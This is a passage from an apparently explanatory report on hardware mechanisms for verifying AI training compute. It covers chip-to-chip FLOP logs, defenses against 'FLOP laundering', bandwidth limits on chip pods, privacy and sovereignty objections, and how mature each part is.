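Developers would lose the freedom to tune their code for the hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which have about half the H100's NVLink bandwidth, and compensated by overlapping calculation with communication. A standard framework might not allow that. Petrie and Aarne also warn that adapting PyTorch would save work but could bring in security flaws, because its programmers didn't write it to keep out hostile users.

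### Counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a limit on the number of operations used to produce any single model. They give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of its data center for inference and 20% for training when the whole data center is training one model. Accurate counters on every chip would not expose the false claim.

Their solution is to make the count travel with the data. They assume that each interlock can measure its own chip's operations. It keeps a log with one line for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds, and updates it as follows:

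1. Before a job, the operator turns every chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. Each interlock creates a new session ID and sets its own chip's count to zero.
3. Whenever a chip sends data to another chip, its interlock attaches a copy of its entire log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sources missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same source, it keeps the higher count.

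If Lᵢ(s) is the count that chip i's log holds for source s, then receiving data from chip j changes it to

max(Lᵢ(s), Lⱼ(s)).

The number of operations that could have influenced chip i's data is the sum of Lᵢ(s) over all sources.

Suppose that chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
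|---|---|---|
| A computes | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends data to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B computes | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends data to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

The total is 3,000, which is correct. If each chip had passed along only a running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and counted its first 2,000 operations twice. Keeping the higher count avoids this because a chip's count never falls during a session, so the higher figure includes the lower one.

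When the finished weights leave the cluster, the hardware signs a copy of the log as a certificate to go with them. For the run on 10,000 chips, the certificate would list 10,000 sessions of about 10²² FLOP each, totaling 10²⁶. If the same chips had trained a hundred separate models, each model's certificate would list 100 sessions totaling 10²⁴. Each chip's counter would show the same number in both cases. Renaming the jobs in the scheduler wouldn't change any of the certificates.

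The method also covers work split over time or between sites. If a run stopped each night, the saved weights would carry the previous days' counts into the next session. In the earlier two-site example, the text from site A would arrive at site B with a log of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the new model's total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

#### Data from outside

An operator could remove the certificate and present the weights or text as new data from outside the system. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering", and propose three defenses:

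- The interlock hashes the incoming data, and an auditor later confirms that people wrote it, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources.
- The interlock admits only data that an auditor first saw some time ago, so that the results of one run can't go straight into the next.
- The interlock admits small amounts without explanation but keeps a running total.

Suppose the system halts any workload at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires outside data to be three months old. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would then take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits for the same case and give 30 months. They think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop several clusters from cooperating on one run at the same time, and the interlock could hold the data for that long. A fast network card can deliver 100 gigabytes per second, so a five-second delay would mean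 holding 500 gigabytes, and the interlock would probably have to limit how fast outside data could arrive.

The allowance for unexplained data is hardest to set for a chatbot. A popular service that received 1.7 terabytes of prompts a day would be taking in more than eight times the size of a model with 100 billion weights. An allowance large enough for that service would be useless on a training cluster, so the verifier would need different limits for the two.

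#### Size and accuracy of the log

Each line needs 28 bytes for an accelerator's ID and count, so a log covering a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes chips usually exchange, but it would be a burden if they sent many short messages. Encrypting the traffic to stop anyone altering a log in transit would add a larger overhead. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of its computing power, though dedicated circuits might reduce this.

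A chip may keep computing while it sends a long message, which would make the attached log out of date. The interlock can add a margin to the count in advance and halt the message if the chip exceeds that margin. The margin doesn't build up as data pass from chip to chip, because each interlock keeps the highest count instead of adding the counts.

The total differs from the legal one. It includes all the work that could have affected the model, so if a chip served customers for a month and then sent one message to a training run, the whole month's work would count. The operator could avoid this by restarting its chips between jobs. The total also includes recalculated intermediate results, which the European Commission excludes. Petrie and Aarne note that it may also omit work on messages a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at synthetic text, although the Commission counts some of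 that work.

Petrie and Aarne favor building the interlock into the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because other companies can replace that part. In NVIDIA's NVL72 system, however, the 72 GPUs in a rack exchange data over NVLink without going through those cards, so the count would have to treat the rack as a single source.

### Limits on fast connections

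A rule can also limit what chips can do together, so that the verifier needs to know less about what they are doing. In a 2024 working paper for the research organization RAND, Kulp and colleagues proposed a "Fixed Set" of chips. As Ansari describes it, the chips in an authorized group, or pod, could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with any chip outside it. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists selling chips in fixed sets as one option for enforcing export rules.

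A pod of 72 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would need about 4.4 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and 44 years to reach 10²⁶. A verifier who was sure that no model could train across several pods would not have to tell training from inference.

The speed limit is hard to set. Ansari mentions a proposal to allow less than 1 gigabyte per second between a chip and any chip outside its pod, from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. The H100's NVLink carries up to 900 gigabytes per second. At exactly 1 gigabyte per second per chip, a pod of 72 could send 72 gigabytes per second, so exchanging 200 gigabytes of gradients would take 2.8 seconds. If each training step took one second to compute, ordinary training would run at about a quarter of its normal speed. Low-communication training that exchanged data every 100 steps would slow by only about 3%.

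To halve the speed of training that exchanged data every 500 steps, the limit would need to be about 0.4 gigabytes per second for the pod, or 6 megabytes per second for each chip. This would barely affect a chatbot, since 6 megabytes is about 1.4 million tokens of text. But loading a new 200-gigabyte model would take more than eight minutes, and a scientific simulation spread across several pods could become impractical. These rough figures ignore drift between copies of the model, which would hurt the operator, and compression, which would partly offset the limit. Ansari found no published analysis of which limits would prevent the largest training runs while still permitting legitimate high-performance computing.

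Cryptography could enforce a limit on pod size. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the operator first declares which devices will communicate. Each guarantee processor encrypts outgoing data so that only approved devices can read it, and an outside body can control the approvals. O'Gara and colleagues think encrypted connections could be used to verify how many chips are working together and, if the risks justified it, to limit the number.

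### Objections and replies

Developers would object that a computation graph reveals how their model works. Petrie and Aarne answer that the guarantee processor can check the graph on the operator's own machine and release only a signed statement that it passed. The hardware's design would be open so the operator could confirm that nothing else left the machine. But if a check failed and the operator disputed the result, an outsider would probably have to look more closely. An outside body that approved connections would also learn the size and layout of every cluster. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension.

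Requiring declarations would burden scientists and other general-purpose users for a risk they didn't create. A climate model may use operations that aren't on an approved menu, and a small laboratory can't easily rewrite its software. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules on them would leave almost all computing alone but would still affect scientists who use those chips. A verifier could let small, fixed pods run undeclared programs and require declarations only for larger groups. This would exempt most research, though large simulations would still need their own approved operations. Petrie and Aarne offer a rough guess that the whole system should add no more than 1–2% to costs in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if governments were strongly committed.

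Governments or vendors could misuse the hardware. Whoever can update the rules can decide what every chip may run, and a state that helped design the system could plant a flaw to sabotage its rivals' work. Petrie and Aarne propose that the hardware accept an update only if a set number of parties have signed it. If five of seven governments had to sign, no four could impose a rule, but any three could block one, including a fix for a security flaw. To prevent operators from ignoring updates, chips could require a periodic license that names the oldest permitted version of the rules. With three-month licenses, an operator could delay a new rule for up to three months, and the licensing body could stop the chips.

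Ansari quotes Petrie and colleagues, who helped design the system, as conceding that fully automatic checks on the chip are "unlikely to be feasible", partly because states would see them as a violation of their sovereignty.

None of this covers chips that lack the hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start work. Replacing network cards would be faster, and Amazon already installs its own in its NVL72 systems. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could add licensing within a year to existing chips with certain fairly common security features. Such an update could switch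 off an unlicensed chip, but it wouldn't check a declared graph.

Declared work also requires the verifier to trust more than a simple counter does. A counter needs intact firmware and a safe key. With declared work, the verifier must also trust the guarantee processor, the interlock, the language for describing graphs, the software that translates kernels into it, and the people who sign updates. Our assumption of intact hardware and keys covers some of these, but a mistake in the translation software could produce a genuine certificate for the wrong description. Petrie and Aarne propose keeping the guarantee processor small enough for outsiders to audit, and comparing randomly chosen chips with the published design. They also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority's result. That would protect against one faulty processor, but not against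 an error in rules that all three had loaded.

### How mature the parts are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. It has no separate entries for declared graphs or approved frameworks, so the table uses the closest category.

| Part of the approach | Closest category | Rating |
|---|---|---|
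| Logs for later audit | On-chip metering; proof of training | Requires R&D |
| Automatic scanning | Workload classification | Deployable if operators cooperate; near-term if they try to evade it |
| Declared graphs, approved frameworks and linked counts | Claims verified by flexible guarantee hardware | Requires R&D |
| Limits on fast connections | Networking restrictions | Near-term in external equipment; speculative on the chip |
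| Approval by several governments | Multiparty control of training runs | Speculative |

"Requires R&D" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The near-term rating for scanning may be too optimistic, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did poorly against some unfamiliar disguises.

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, expected that a concerted effort could demonstrate prototypes by the end of 2025. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention in April 2025 measures power at high resolution, a much smaller task than checking a graph. They estimate that roughly 50 to 90 person-years of work remain before the parts are combined, including about 24 for the graph language, its checks and the translation software. They put the budget at $10 million to $100 million. *Verification for International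 AI Governance* (2025) judges that verification of data-center AI appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

Petrie and Aarne wanted systems ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. They thought deployment would take two to four years even if the parts were easy to integrate, and longer if chip designers had to build them in. Routine repair is one obstacle. When Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. Engineers need to reach failed chips quickly, but an enclosure that anyone can open for repairs gives much weaker protection against tampering.
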